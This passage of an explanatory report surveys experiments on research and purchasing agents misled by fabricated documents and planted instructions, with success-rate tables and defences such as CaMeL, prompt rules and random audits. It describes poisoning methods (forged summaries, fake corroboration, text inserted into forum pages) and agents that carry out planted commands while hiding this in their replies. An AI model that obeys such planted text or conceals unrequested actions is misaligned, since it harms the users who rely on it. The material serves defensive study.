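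So the association corrects the agent's mistaken belief that repeat orders make suppliers reliable. It truthfully reveals that suppliers who offer discounts get more repeat orders but are no more reliable than others. If repeat orders made suppliers reliable, discounts would too, so the agent correctly concludes that reliability leads to repeat orders. The association then offers a complete new story, in which membership makes suppliers reliable and reliability brings repeat orders. The naïve agent accepts this story because it fits all the data. The agent is now right about repeat orders, but it has also replaced a true belief about membership with a false one, and this second change costs it money.

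A simpler agent that couldn't follow the argument about discounts would have kept its correct belief about membership. Similarly, a model can obey a planted instruction only if it understands it. The misled agent had become better at inference but no better at understanding the sender's motives. A sophisticated agent avoids the mistake because it notices that the data fit equally well if reliability leads to membership. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that no selection of true data can persuade a sophisticated receiver that causation runs opposite to its real direction.

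True data can still mislead it in another way. In their main example, a business school wants an employee to believe that an MBA raises earnings. In the example it doesn't, and ability and social skills lead people both to take the degree and to earn more. The school reveals data on work experience, which also raises earnings. Experience and MBAs are unrelated in the whole population but related among people with the same earnings. The only causal story about these three variables that fits this pattern is one in which the degree and experience both raise earnings. The sophisticated employee rules out every alternative it can build from the three variables and wrongly concludes that the MBA raises earnings.

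The employer needs more evidence to undo this than the school needed. If the employer reveals only the role of ability, the degree and earnings remain related among equally able people, so the employee still believes in a causal link between them. To remove that belief, the employer has to reveal every common cause of the two. The employer could have done better by presenting data from a scholarship lottery before the school spoke. The data would have convinced the employee that high earnings lead people to take MBAs, which is also false but would have blocked the school's argument.

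This result depends on the assumption that the employee never suspects a variable it hasn't seen. The school's data also fit the true explanation, in which ability and social skills affect both who gets a degree and how much they earn. An employee that allowed for hidden common causes would therefore not have to accept the school's conclusion. If it saw both the experience data and the lottery data, it could work out that a hidden cause must exist. But Burkovskaya and Starkov point out that hidden causes can explain any data, so a receiver that allows for them also needs a rule for when to stop suspecting them.

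## What do research agents do with a fabricated document?

In the models so far, buyers either reason perfectly or make one kind of error chosen by the modeler. Researchers have also tested real research agents by adding false documents to the pages an agent searches and checking which claims reach its final answer.

### One false summary against the records

*DRNoise* (2026) gives agents 100 questions whose answers are spread over business records. One question asks which supplier held a current safety certification on 31 March 2024 and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single document gives the answer, so the agent has to find a directory that links vendor code V-73 to Brindle Components, then the date that vendor's certificate expires, then the scheduled and actual arrival times of its shipments. A second set of records, filed under payment account numbers, leads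 to the same answer.

Each agent answers every question under two conditions, with and without an extra document in the collection it searches. The extra document is written like an ordinary business report and states a wrong answer outright. For the supplier question, it is a trade publication's review praising Orison Fabrication. The rest of the collection stays the same, including both sets of true records. The agent can search up to 100 times, and each search returns extracts from five documents.

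| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The last column covers only questions that the model answered correctly without the false document. (Qwen3-32B's small drop is no sign of robustness, since it could rarely answer the questions in the first place.)

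The result also held with another agent program and another search method. MiroFlow, a research agent running GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, fell from 70% to 22%. With a keyword search engine, GPT-5.4 got only 23 questions right without the false document, and it switched to the planted answer on all 23 once the document was added.

### Reasoning, or the decision to keep checking?

*DRNoise* analyses a single run of GPT-5.4 in detail. The agent's searches returned both the false document and at least one true record for every question, so it didn't fail because the true records were hidden. But it searched less when the false document was present, an average of 4.5 times per question instead of 7.1, and collected a complete set of records for 16 questions instead of 45.

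It could also draw the right conclusion from the records when it had them. Given all the records directly, it answered all 100 questions correctly, and 91 when the false document was included. When it had to search, with the false document planted, it answered only 12 correctly and switched to the planted answer on 68. Since it got only 9 wrong when given the records and the false document together, it must have answered at least 59 of those 68 correctly in that condition.

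Telling the agent to check its answer helped, and a more specific instruction helped more. A general instruction to verify the answer against the evidence raised the score from 12 to 28. The score rose to 67 when the agent was warned that some documents were summaries that gave an answer directly, and was told to trust the underlying records over them. This second instruction describes the attack in advance, so the higher score measures what the model can do when it knows what to look for. The same instruction might not help against another kind of forgery.

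GPT-5.4 accepted the planted answer on 84% of the questions it could otherwise answer, on 69% with the general instruction, and on 20% with the specific one. If the purchasing agent accepted forged certificates at those rates and never rejected a genuine one, it would detect 16%, 31% and 80% of forgeries. The first two rates are below the threshold of one third, so the agent would earn nothing. At the third, it would earn 0.28 per supplier.

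*DRNoise* also includes a mathematical model of stopping. Suppose the agent has read the false claim and needs *m* pieces of evidence from the records to refute it. Before each search, it stops with probability *s* and gives the planted answer. If it continues, the search turns up the next piece with probability *p*. With no limit on the number of searches, the chance that it refutes the claim before stopping is

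((1 − *s*)*p* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*))^*m*.

The fraction in brackets is the chance that the agent finds the next piece before it stops, and this has to happen *m* times in a row. Suppose the agent needs four pieces and each search has a 50% chance of finding the next one.

| Chance of stopping before each search | Refutes the claim within 10 searches | Refutes it with unlimited searches |
|---|---|---|
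| 20% | 19% | 20% |
| 10% | 40% | 45% |
| 0 | 83% | 100% |

An agent that stops a fifth of the time gains about one percentage point from an unlimited budget. Halving its tendency to stop more than doubles its chance of refuting the claim. (The formula describes the worst case under these assumptions. An agent does better if one search can turn up several pieces at once.)

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern in an earlier experiment, which added one unreliable page to real search results in 300 test cases. An agent running GPT-4.1-mini could use up to 3, 6 or 9 searches. When the agent chose how many to use, the page misled it in about 74% of cases at every budget. When it had to use them all, the rate fell to 50% with 3 searches, 44% with 6 and 37% with 9.

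More searching is not always enough. *DRNoise* describes a run in which the agent searched nine times, compared with five when the false document was absent. By the seventh search it had records that identified the right supplier, and another showing that a delivery from the planted supplier, Rook Machining, was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. The ninth search returned the late delivery again, but the agent still answered Rook Machining. It failed because of how it used the evidence it had. The run was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

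The false document in *DRNoise* also has an unusual advantage because no other document states an answer directly. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer just as directly, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63. Fabrication may therefore work best on questions that nobody else has answered directly, which probably include many questions about a particular supplier.

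### False conclusions in long reports

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested two open-source agents that write long reports, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. One set of documents claimed that a chemistry program has a new command for modelling electric fields, and that 92% of research groups in the field already use it. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if the report endorsed it, rather than just mentioning or quoting it.

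No report adopted the false conclusion without the fabricated documents, but 54.7% did when there was a single one. Adding more raised the rate only slightly, to a peak of 61% with three. Whether the documents came first or last in the search results also made little difference.

Timing mattered far more. When up to three fabricated documents appeared in the first search, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 85.5% when the documents appeared after the last search, just before the agent wrote its report. By then, the agent could no longer search for evidence against them. This fits the idea that agents resist false documents mainly by coming across other material later, and much less by rejecting them when they read them.

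More capable models did not do consistently better. The index in this table is a general capability score from the firm Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Capability index | Adoption in DeerFlow | Adoption in WebThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro | 22 | 76% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34 | 60% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44 | 65% | 60% |

Three models are too few to establish a trend, but all three had already identified every one of these documents as misleading. They were among five models that checked each document using web search, and Zhu and colleagues kept only the documents that all five rejected. The models could therefore recognize the documents as misleading when asked to check them, but didn't apply that skill during research. Similarly, models in *Under the Influence* rated bad advice poorly and followed it anyway. The selection also excluded any forgery that fooled at least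 one of the checkers, and such forgeries might be even more effective.

A document's apparent source also affected how often agents adopted its false conclusion. The adoption rate was 61% for documents attributed to prestigious institutions and 46% for those attributed to obscure ones. By format, it was 61% for documents that looked like research papers, 53% for blogs, 44% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. The institution mattered more for Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, which adopted 54% of false conclusions from prestigious sources and 8% from obscure ones.

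Gemini's caution is sensible if the source is real, but a fabricator can choose the source's name. The documents attributed to prestigious and obscure institutions were equally well written and differed only in details such as the publisher's name and web address. Other features that attract agents are just as easy to add. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) lists five that make language models more likely to retrieve and cite a page: accurate technical terms, a summary near the top, citations in the text, statistics, and safety guidance.

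Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow, where adoption had been 60% to 76% depending on the model. Adoption fell to 37–57% when they told the agent to treat everything as unverified until reliable evidence supported it, and to 20–58% when a second agent checked the finished report claim by claim. Using both defences worked best for two models, lowering adoption to as little as 15%, but Intern-S1-Pro's rate was 62%, higher than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false documents again and take them as support.

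### Newer models and more reasoning

The most capable models in these experiments are Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger ones have come out since. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both and eight other models on shopping questions. The researchers added pages about invented brands to a collection of about 72,000 real web pages, so an agent that recommended one of these brands had certainly been fooled. They presented the false claim in three ways: as a bare assertion, inside a natural-looking guide or review, and with ratings, certificates and reports that seemed to corroborate it.

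The table gives the percentage of questions on which four of the agents recommended an invented brand after seeing it.

| Model | Bare claim | Claim in a guide or review | Apparent corroboration | Apparent corroboration, with a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 39 | 52 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 | 48 | 47 | 43 |
| Kimi-K3 | 38 | 32 | 36 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 45 | 32 | 23 |

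Each figure is based on at most 120 questions, so small differences may be due to chance. But the best-known models clearly weren't the safest. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that anyone can download, was fooled less often by apparent corroboration than Claude Opus 4.8 was.

Within a single model, though, more reasoning did help. Bi and colleagues ran two models with reasoning mode on and off. Without a warning, reasoning lowered the share of bad recommendations from 48% to 38% for Kimi-K3 and from 50% to 34% for Qwen3.8-27B. With a warning, it lowered the share from 30% to 21% for Kimi-K3 and from 43% to 24% for Qwen3.8-27B. Dong and colleagues also found that reasoning models from 2025 tended to be harder to mislead than other models. This is the most direct evidence so far that reasoning effort protects an agent from fabricated facts. It's less clear whether reasoning helped the models draw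 better conclusions from the same pages or led them to check more.

Agents in this experiment seldom looked for and read independent evidence about an invented brand. They did so in about 2% of cases without a warning and about 17% with one. In the 23 cases where a warned agent first accepted a brand and then obtained independent evidence, it dropped the brand 17 times. Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely leads to correction, but their counts suggest that checking itself was rare. The warning also increased the amount of text the models processed by about a quarter and made their answers slightly less useful.

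Agents can also resist direct false praise when honest pages contradict it. Luo and colleagues invented five products in each of 20 categories and gave an agent 18 honest pages per category. When three pages added by an attacker called the third-best product the best overall, the agent read them in all 100 runs but never made that product its top pick.

The attack worked better when the added pages promoted an invented measure of quality on which the third-best product scored highest, such as a "Transient Load Stability Index" for portable power stations. That product became the top pick in 16 of 100 runs, and in 28 when there were only six honest pages. The honest pages contradicted the claim that the product was best, but they didn't mention the new measure. The three models ran without their thinking mode, so they may have been easier to fool than usual.

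Being suspicious of everything had a drawback here too. In two of the models, an instruction to cross-check sources lowered the attacker's success rate from 20% to about 9%. But when nobody was attacking, it also lowered the share of correct top picks from 100% to 86%, mostly because the agent more often declined to choose.

### Text added to pages that agents already read

A supplier can add a comment to a page that already ranks well in search results, so it doesn't need a high-ranking website of its own. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research agents. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The agents kept retrieving the same few pages, however a question was worded. One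 agent retrieved the same YouTube page for 11 questions comparing products.

For each topic, Zhang and colleagues added about 13 words praising an invented product or business to the user-written page that an agent retrieved most often. They inserted the words by intercepting the agent's search results, so the real page never changed. The three agents named the invented item in 22% to 37% of all their reports, and in 38% to 51% of runs where they retrieved the altered page. Much of the difficulty was therefore in getting the agent to retrieve the page. Altering three pages instead of one raised the overall range to 33–46%.

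Surrounding the false text with honest text gave only limited protection. In another test, the agents read whole discussion threads, and the added text made up less than 4% of what they retrieved. They still named the invented item in 30% to 53% of the runs in which it came up. The subject mattered more. An invented roadside assistance service got into 45% to 100% of the reports from such runs, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency got into at most 30%, possibly because the models are more cautious about unknown cryptocurrencies.

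Filters that look for strange text don't stop the attack, because the added text was more fluent than what ordinary users write. Ignoring user-written pages would block it, and in one agent this hardly lowered the measured quality of the reports. But it would discard what real customers wrote, which may be the only evidence about a supplier that the supplier didn't produce.

GPT-4o-mini, a language model from 2024, wrote all these reports, and a newer model might be more careful. Zhang and colleagues didn't attack any commercial agents, because that would have meant putting false text on the real web, but they did count how often those agents cited user-written pages. Such pages made up 12% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but only 0.4% (3 of 748) in those of OpenAI's research agent, so commercial agents may differ a lot in how exposed they are to this kind of attack.

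An agent's memory can preserve a false claim. Co-STORM, one of the three agents, stores sources and interim findings, and it adds a text to the store once any part of the system has cited it. The altered text was added every time the agent retrieved it. WebThinker condenses what it reads into notes. This may sometimes drop a false claim, and WebThinker did adopt fewer early false conclusions than DeerFlow. But Zhu and colleagues also found runs in which it recalled a false claim from an early search while writing the report. These memories last for only one report, but if a purchasing agent kept its notes between orders, one forged page could affect many later purchases.

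### Cases outside the laboratory

In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and filled the web with fake expert reviews, rankings and user testimonials for it. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Bi and colleagues. Dong and colleagues describe a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed the developer's private key, and about $2,500 was lost.

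After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their study, moderators of online forums about medical supplements reported that bad actors were already posting content meant to influence AI answers. Zhang and colleagues then simulated such an attack with 460 questions adapted from these forums. Altering one page led the agent to recommend a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

Less deliberate misinformation is also common. Dong and colleagues sampled 8,933 highly ranked search results and traced 4.3% to content farms or similarly unreliable sites. When they let a small model use search to answer 1,000 health questions, it changed 46 of its yes-or-no answers, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

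The experiments are a poor basis for estimating how often agents are misled in practice. *SafeSearch* kept only test cases that had already fooled a small model, and *DRNoise* includes a false document for every question in one condition. If one question in twenty had such a document, GPT-5.4's average accuracy would fall only from about 82% to 78%, and an agent would usually be right to trust plain summaries. But a dishonest supplier fabricates evidence on the questions that decide whether it gets the order, so an average over all questions understates the purchasing agent's risk.

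*DRNoise* is also easier for agents than the web because it guarantees that true records exist and that a search can find them. An agent that keeps looking will therefore usually find a reason to reject the false answer. On the web, if a supplier invents a factory, there may be no record showing that the factory doesn't exist, so the agent has to judge from the absence of records. That absence is good evidence against the factory if almost every real factory leaves independent traces, but it is much weaker for a new or small supplier, whose real factory may have left none.

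## Do stronger models resist planted instructions?

An agent that buys because of a forged certificate is wrong about the supplier. A command planted in a web page can lead an agent to pay a stranger by misleading it about whom to obey, even if it has no false beliefs about any supplier.

Reasoning is more likely to prevent this kind of mistake. The purchasing agent can't tell from a certificate how many unreliable suppliers forge one, but to judge a command, it mainly needs to know who gave it. The software around a model usually marks which text came from the user and which came from a tool, so the agent often already has that information in its context.

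A planted instruction has no authority, but it can be hard to recognise because people often want an agent to act on what it reads. Someone who asks an agent to set up a program expects it to follow the setup steps in the program's files, so the agent has to decide which steps belong to the job. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, say that a model must be able to divide its context into parts, such as instructions and data. There must also be written rules for what to do when instructions conflict, and the model must know these rules and apply them to cases unlike those in its training. Their evidence that reasoning helps concerns only applying the rules.

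### More time to think

Zaremba and colleagues tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, they gave the model a question and a web page that contained the right answer, but they added commands to the page telling the model to output a particular word instead. As the model spent more computation on reasoning, the share of successful attacks fell to zero in most settings, although nobody had trained the models against these attacks. The facts on the page were unchanged, so this test measured whether the model followed planted commands, not whether it believed false information. On tasks where the rules left room for interpretation, more reasoning often didn't help.

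*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 12 smaller models that anyone can download. Each test item had a main instruction, a text to work on, and an unrelated command inside that text. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored the command about 35% of the time when it could reason for only 100 tokens (words or parts of words), and about 75% of the time when it could reason for 16,000.

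Wu and colleagues think this happened mainly because their prompt told the model not to follow instructions in the text. With more reasoning, the model was more likely to notice and apply that rule. A purchasing agent whose owner never wrote such a rule might gain less from more reasoning.

Other comparisons show smaller gains. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that year in which turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini. In a later test on a fixed set of attacks, 35% succeeded against Kimi K2 without thinking and 30% with it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) may explain the differences. It proposes that extra computation helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most from thinking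 longer.

### When outsiders can see or act on the reasoning

These gains apply when only the final answer matters. Wu and colleagues also examined the reasoning and counted any harmful content in it as a failure, whatever the model finally answered. By this measure, longer reasoning made models much less robust. The robustness of one model, R1-Qwen-14B, fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000.

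They explain this with a simple bound. If each token has at least a probability *p* of being harmful, whatever came before it, then the probability that *L* tokens include at least one harmful token is at least

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

With *p* = 0.0001, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

The measure is harsh, since a model that repeats a planted command while deciding to ignore it could count as a failure. Wu and colleagues say the result is of less practical concern for planted instructions, because the attacker usually wants to change what the model finally does. It matters more when the reasoning contains secrets. For example, a purchasing agent might write down the highest price it will pay, and a supplier who could read that would ask for exactly that price. Hiding the reasoning helps but isn't completely reliable. In a public contest to extract the hidden reasoning of o1-preview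 and o1-mini, participants succeeded at least ten times with each model in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

Longer reasoning can also do direct harm if the agent acts while it is still thinking. Many newer models call tools in the middle of their reasoning, and a model that changes its mind after sending a payment can't take it back. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they could call tools as they reasoned. The share of cases in which Phi-4-reason made at least one unsafe call rose from 0% to about 13% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The models had no built-in ability to use tools, so this is only a rough guide to how current agents behave. It still suggests that an agent should finish thinking before it takes any step it can't undo.

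### Are more capable models harder to command?

In the 2025 competition, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. Attacks through third-party data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found only a limited correlation between robustness and a model's size, capability or reasoning computation. GPT-4.5, for instance, was about ten times larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but was not proportionally more robust.

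A second competition, in 2026, covered only planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which an agent does ordinary work, such as sorting emails or fixing a program, and an attacker controls part of one item that it reads. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

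Attacks succeeded from 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but the correlation was weak and could easily be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. Within the Claude family, though, the success rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus.

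These rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve per attempt, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But even the most robust model failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, with success rates from 44% to 81%. Attacks that had worked on the vulnerable Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. An attacker who doesn't know which model a purchasing agent uses could therefore develop an attack on the most robust model and expect it to work on many others.

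*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on longer jobs. Each model worked in an isolated computer environment on 40 tasks, such as repairing software or organising files, with commands planted in the material it came across. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4, and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. Attack success was again only weakly correlated with general capability (r = −0.28).

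GPT-5 often treated planted commands as legitimate requirements of the job and carried them out along with the user's request. It still finished the requested work in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would usually have noticed nothing wrong. The agent could plan and persist until the work was done, but it misjudged which instructions belonged to the task.

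The program around the model also matters. Nguyen and colleagues ran their main tests in a simple agent program called Mini-SWE-Agent. When they repeated attacks that had succeeded there on the same models in two commercial programs, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22% succeeded again. Part of this drop would probably have occurred even in the same program, since Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often fail when repeated on the same model.

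### Models that are too weak to obey

A planted instruction does harm only if the agent obeys it and manages to carry it out. Suppose a weak model obeys 60% of planted instructions but can complete only 15% of those, so 9% of attacks succeed. If a strong model obeys only 20% but can complete 95% of those, 19% of attacks succeed. Judged by attack success alone, the weak model looks about twice as safe, even though it obeys three times as often.

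*INFUSE* gives some idea of how much this matters because it measures attacks in two ways. A language model judges whether the planted command influenced the agent's actions, and automatic checks look for the harmful result, such as a stolen file or a changed password.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that influenced the agent | Attacks with a harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.5% | 29.9% | 16.2% |
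| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 17.5% | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |

The two least capable models in the table produced the harmful result only about half as often as the command influenced them, while for GPT-5 the two rates were almost equal. By results alone, Llama-3.2-3B would look considerably safer than GPT-5, but planted commands influenced it slightly more often. (The comparison is rough. The checks found more successful attacks on GPT-5.4 than the judge did, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the judge tends to miss some.)

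Incompetence can't fully explain GPT-5-Nano's low rate, because planted commands seldom influenced it. It may have resisted them, or it may have read fewer of them, since a model that stops early never reaches a command in the tenth file. Models that took more steps on the same tasks without an attack were also easier to attack (r of about 0.50), but a given model's longer runs were no more vulnerable than its shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit cut its runs short.

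*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) found that larger models were often easier to misuse. The researchers tested teams of agents in which one corrupted agent tried to get the others to do something harmful. The corrupted agent succeeded in 68% of cases with the small version of Llama and 82% with the large one, and in 62% with GPT-4o-mini and 76% with GPT-4.1. But it ran on the same model as its victims, so the larger models also faced a more skilful manipulator. When the researchers instead put a fixed command into a tool's output, the success rates for the two Llama models were much closer, at 27.5% and 30.9%.

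Zaremba and colleagues saw a similar effect within one model. With very little reasoning, some attacks failed, apparently because the model couldn't work out what the attacker wanted. Attack success rates rose with a bit more reasoning, then fell towards zero with a lot more. A fairer test of resistance would therefore include only harmful actions that the model can complete when its own user asks for them.

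### The newest models

Models released in 2026 resist planted instructions far better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's automated tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 96.23%, so Sol failed about 18 times as often. On 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

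Claude and Gemini models have improved too. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, had the best result up to then on a Gray Swan benchmark. Digital Applied (2026) cites a 0.41% success rate for attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Dziemian and colleagues tested attacks that had already worked on at least one model, and 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

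General intelligence may not explain the improvement in these newer models. They are more capable than their predecessors, but OpenAI also trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red to make it resist malicious instructions without becoming worse at legitimate tasks. Judging by the three versions of GPT-5.6, the training may matter more. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, the most capable version, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Greater capability brought no extra protection within that generation, while the next round of training came with a large improvement.

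Training is well suited to planted instructions because a developer can check automatically whether a model obeyed one and reward it if it didn't. The right response to a certificate, however, depends on whether it is genuine. A developer can label training examples as genuine or forged, but the model can learn to tell them apart only if the forgeries differ in a way it can see.

A model with a good average rate can also be vulnerable in particular settings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 79%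 after eight attempts. It took about 200, which suggests that some situations were easy to exploit and others very hard, so an attacker gains more from finding a weak situation than from repeating an attack in a strong one.

Whether a low success rate deters attackers depends on their costs, as it did with forged certificates. If an agent follows planted instructions 0.21% of the time, planting one loses money only if each attempt costs more than 0.21% of what a success brings in. A single web page may reach thousands of agents, which makes each attempt very cheap. A successful instruction can also be worth much more than one sale if it gives the attacker access to the buyer's bank account.

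### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

A developer can also change the system around the model. Nguyen and colleagues compared several simple defences on five models, using selected attacks and tasks where agents were especially vulnerable.

| Defence | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Instruction in the prompt to ignore embedded commands | 14% |
| Markers around text from outside | 26% |
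| Paraphrasing text before the agent reads it | 42% |
| Separate model that screens for unsafe content | 44% |

The plain instruction worked best, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that models resist better when they have an explicit rule to apply. It also affected task completion, which rose sharply for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite but fell by 17 percentage points for Gemma-3-12B. Paraphrasing made attacks on two of the five models more successful.

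All of these defences still rely on a model to recognise or refuse a planted command. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that keep untrusted text away from the decision about what to do next. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a well-known example. It divides the agent's work between two language models and an ordinary program.

Suppose a company asks its purchasing agent to order 500 valves from the cheapest certified supplier on its approved list. The first model, the planner, receives this request but none of the suppliers' pages. It writes the whole plan as a short program that fetches each supplier's page, extracts the price and certification status, discards uncertified suppliers, and orders from the cheapest one left.

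The second model reads the pages. It has no tools, so it can't search, send messages or pay anyone. It only returns the values that the plan asks for, such as a number for the price and a yes or no for certification. If a page contains a command to pay someone else, that command can't add a step to the plan, because the planner never sees the page.

A fixed plan doesn't prevent every attack, though. If the plan says to pay the account number on a supplier's invoice, someone who can alter the invoice can redirect the money without adding a step. CaMeL therefore runs the plan in an interpreter, a program that records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each action, the interpreter checks this record against rules that people wrote in advance. If a rule allowed payments only to accounts in the company's own records, the interpreter would stop a payment to an account number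 taken from an invoice or ask the user to approve it.

The protection depends on the interpreter working correctly and the rules covering the harmful action, not on how capable the models are. Even if the reading model followed every command, it couldn't make the payment, so a thousand attempts are no more effective than one. The protection may also weaken if approval requests are so frequent that users start approving everything.

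The main drawback is reduced flexibility, because the planner has to decide what to do before it sees what the pages contain. This is easy for an order of valves but hard for a research agent, which chooses its next search based on what it has just read. It is also hard for the agent that sets up a program by following the steps in the program's files, since CaMeL keeps that kind of text away from the planner. Developers can relax the separation for such tasks, but that again gives outside text some influence over the agent's actions.

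Other designs restrict actions without fixing the whole plan. Nguyen and colleagues mention Progent, which limits an agent's privileges with programmable rules, and ShieldAgent, which converts safety policies into a form that software can check. With such rules, the purchasing agent could read and plan freely but could not pay an unknown account or exceed its budget.

### Why false facts get through

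Suppose every unreliable supplier forges a certificate and the company has no approved list, so 60% of the suppliers are unreliable, as before. CaMeL's reading model correctly detects a certificate on each page. Following its plan, the agent treats all the suppliers as certified and sends the payments to the right accounts. Although no outside text has added a step or broken a rule, the agent loses an average of 0.2 per supplier, the same as the credulous agent lost without protection.

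The plan has to let some outside information affect the outcome, or there would be no reason to read the pages. Here the certification status decides who gets the order, so a supplier that can control this value doesn't need to command the agent. A planted instruction might even cause the reading model to output "yes" for a supplier with no certificate. CaMeL would prevent the instruction from triggering a new action, but the planner's program would still receive the false answer.

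GPT-5.6 Sol's strong resistance to planted instructions didn't make it equally resistant to false claims. In OpenAI's tests, planted instructions succeeded against it 3.77% of the time. When given Bi and colleagues' shopping questions, it recommended an invented brand in 33% to 48% of cases. The tests differ in many ways, so the ratio between these figures means little.

CaMeL records where values came from, which could help with false facts if someone wrote a suitable rule. For example, the company could require that the certification status come from the issuer's register, not the supplier's page. The protection would then come from verification and would depend on how reliable the register is.

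A fixed plan may even make false facts harder to catch. In the experiments with false documents, agents resisted mainly by continuing to search until they found contradicting evidence. An agent that notices something odd about a certificate can look up the factory's address or call the issuer if it is free to add steps after reading. Under a fixed plan, it will place the order without those checks unless the planner included them in advance.

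## Do occasional checks and penalties restore reliability?

The purchasing agent could ask the issuer about every certificate before placing an order. That takes time and money, so it might check only some of them. Whether this is enough depends on what a supplier would lose if a check exposed a forgery.

Suppose the agent audits each certificate with probability *a*, at random, and an audit always reveals whether the certificate is genuine. A supplier caught with a forgery loses the sale and also pays a penalty *P*, measured in sales, so *P* = 9 means that the penalty costs as much as nine sales bring in. Forging costs *c*, as before. On average, an unreliable supplier gains this much by forging a certificate:

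(1 − *a*) − *aP* − *c*.

The first term is the sale it makes if no audit happens, the second is the expected penalty, and the third is the cost of the forgery. Forging stops being profitable when *a* is at least

(1 − *c*)/(1 + *P*).

| Penalty *P* | Audits needed if forging is free | Audits needed if *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
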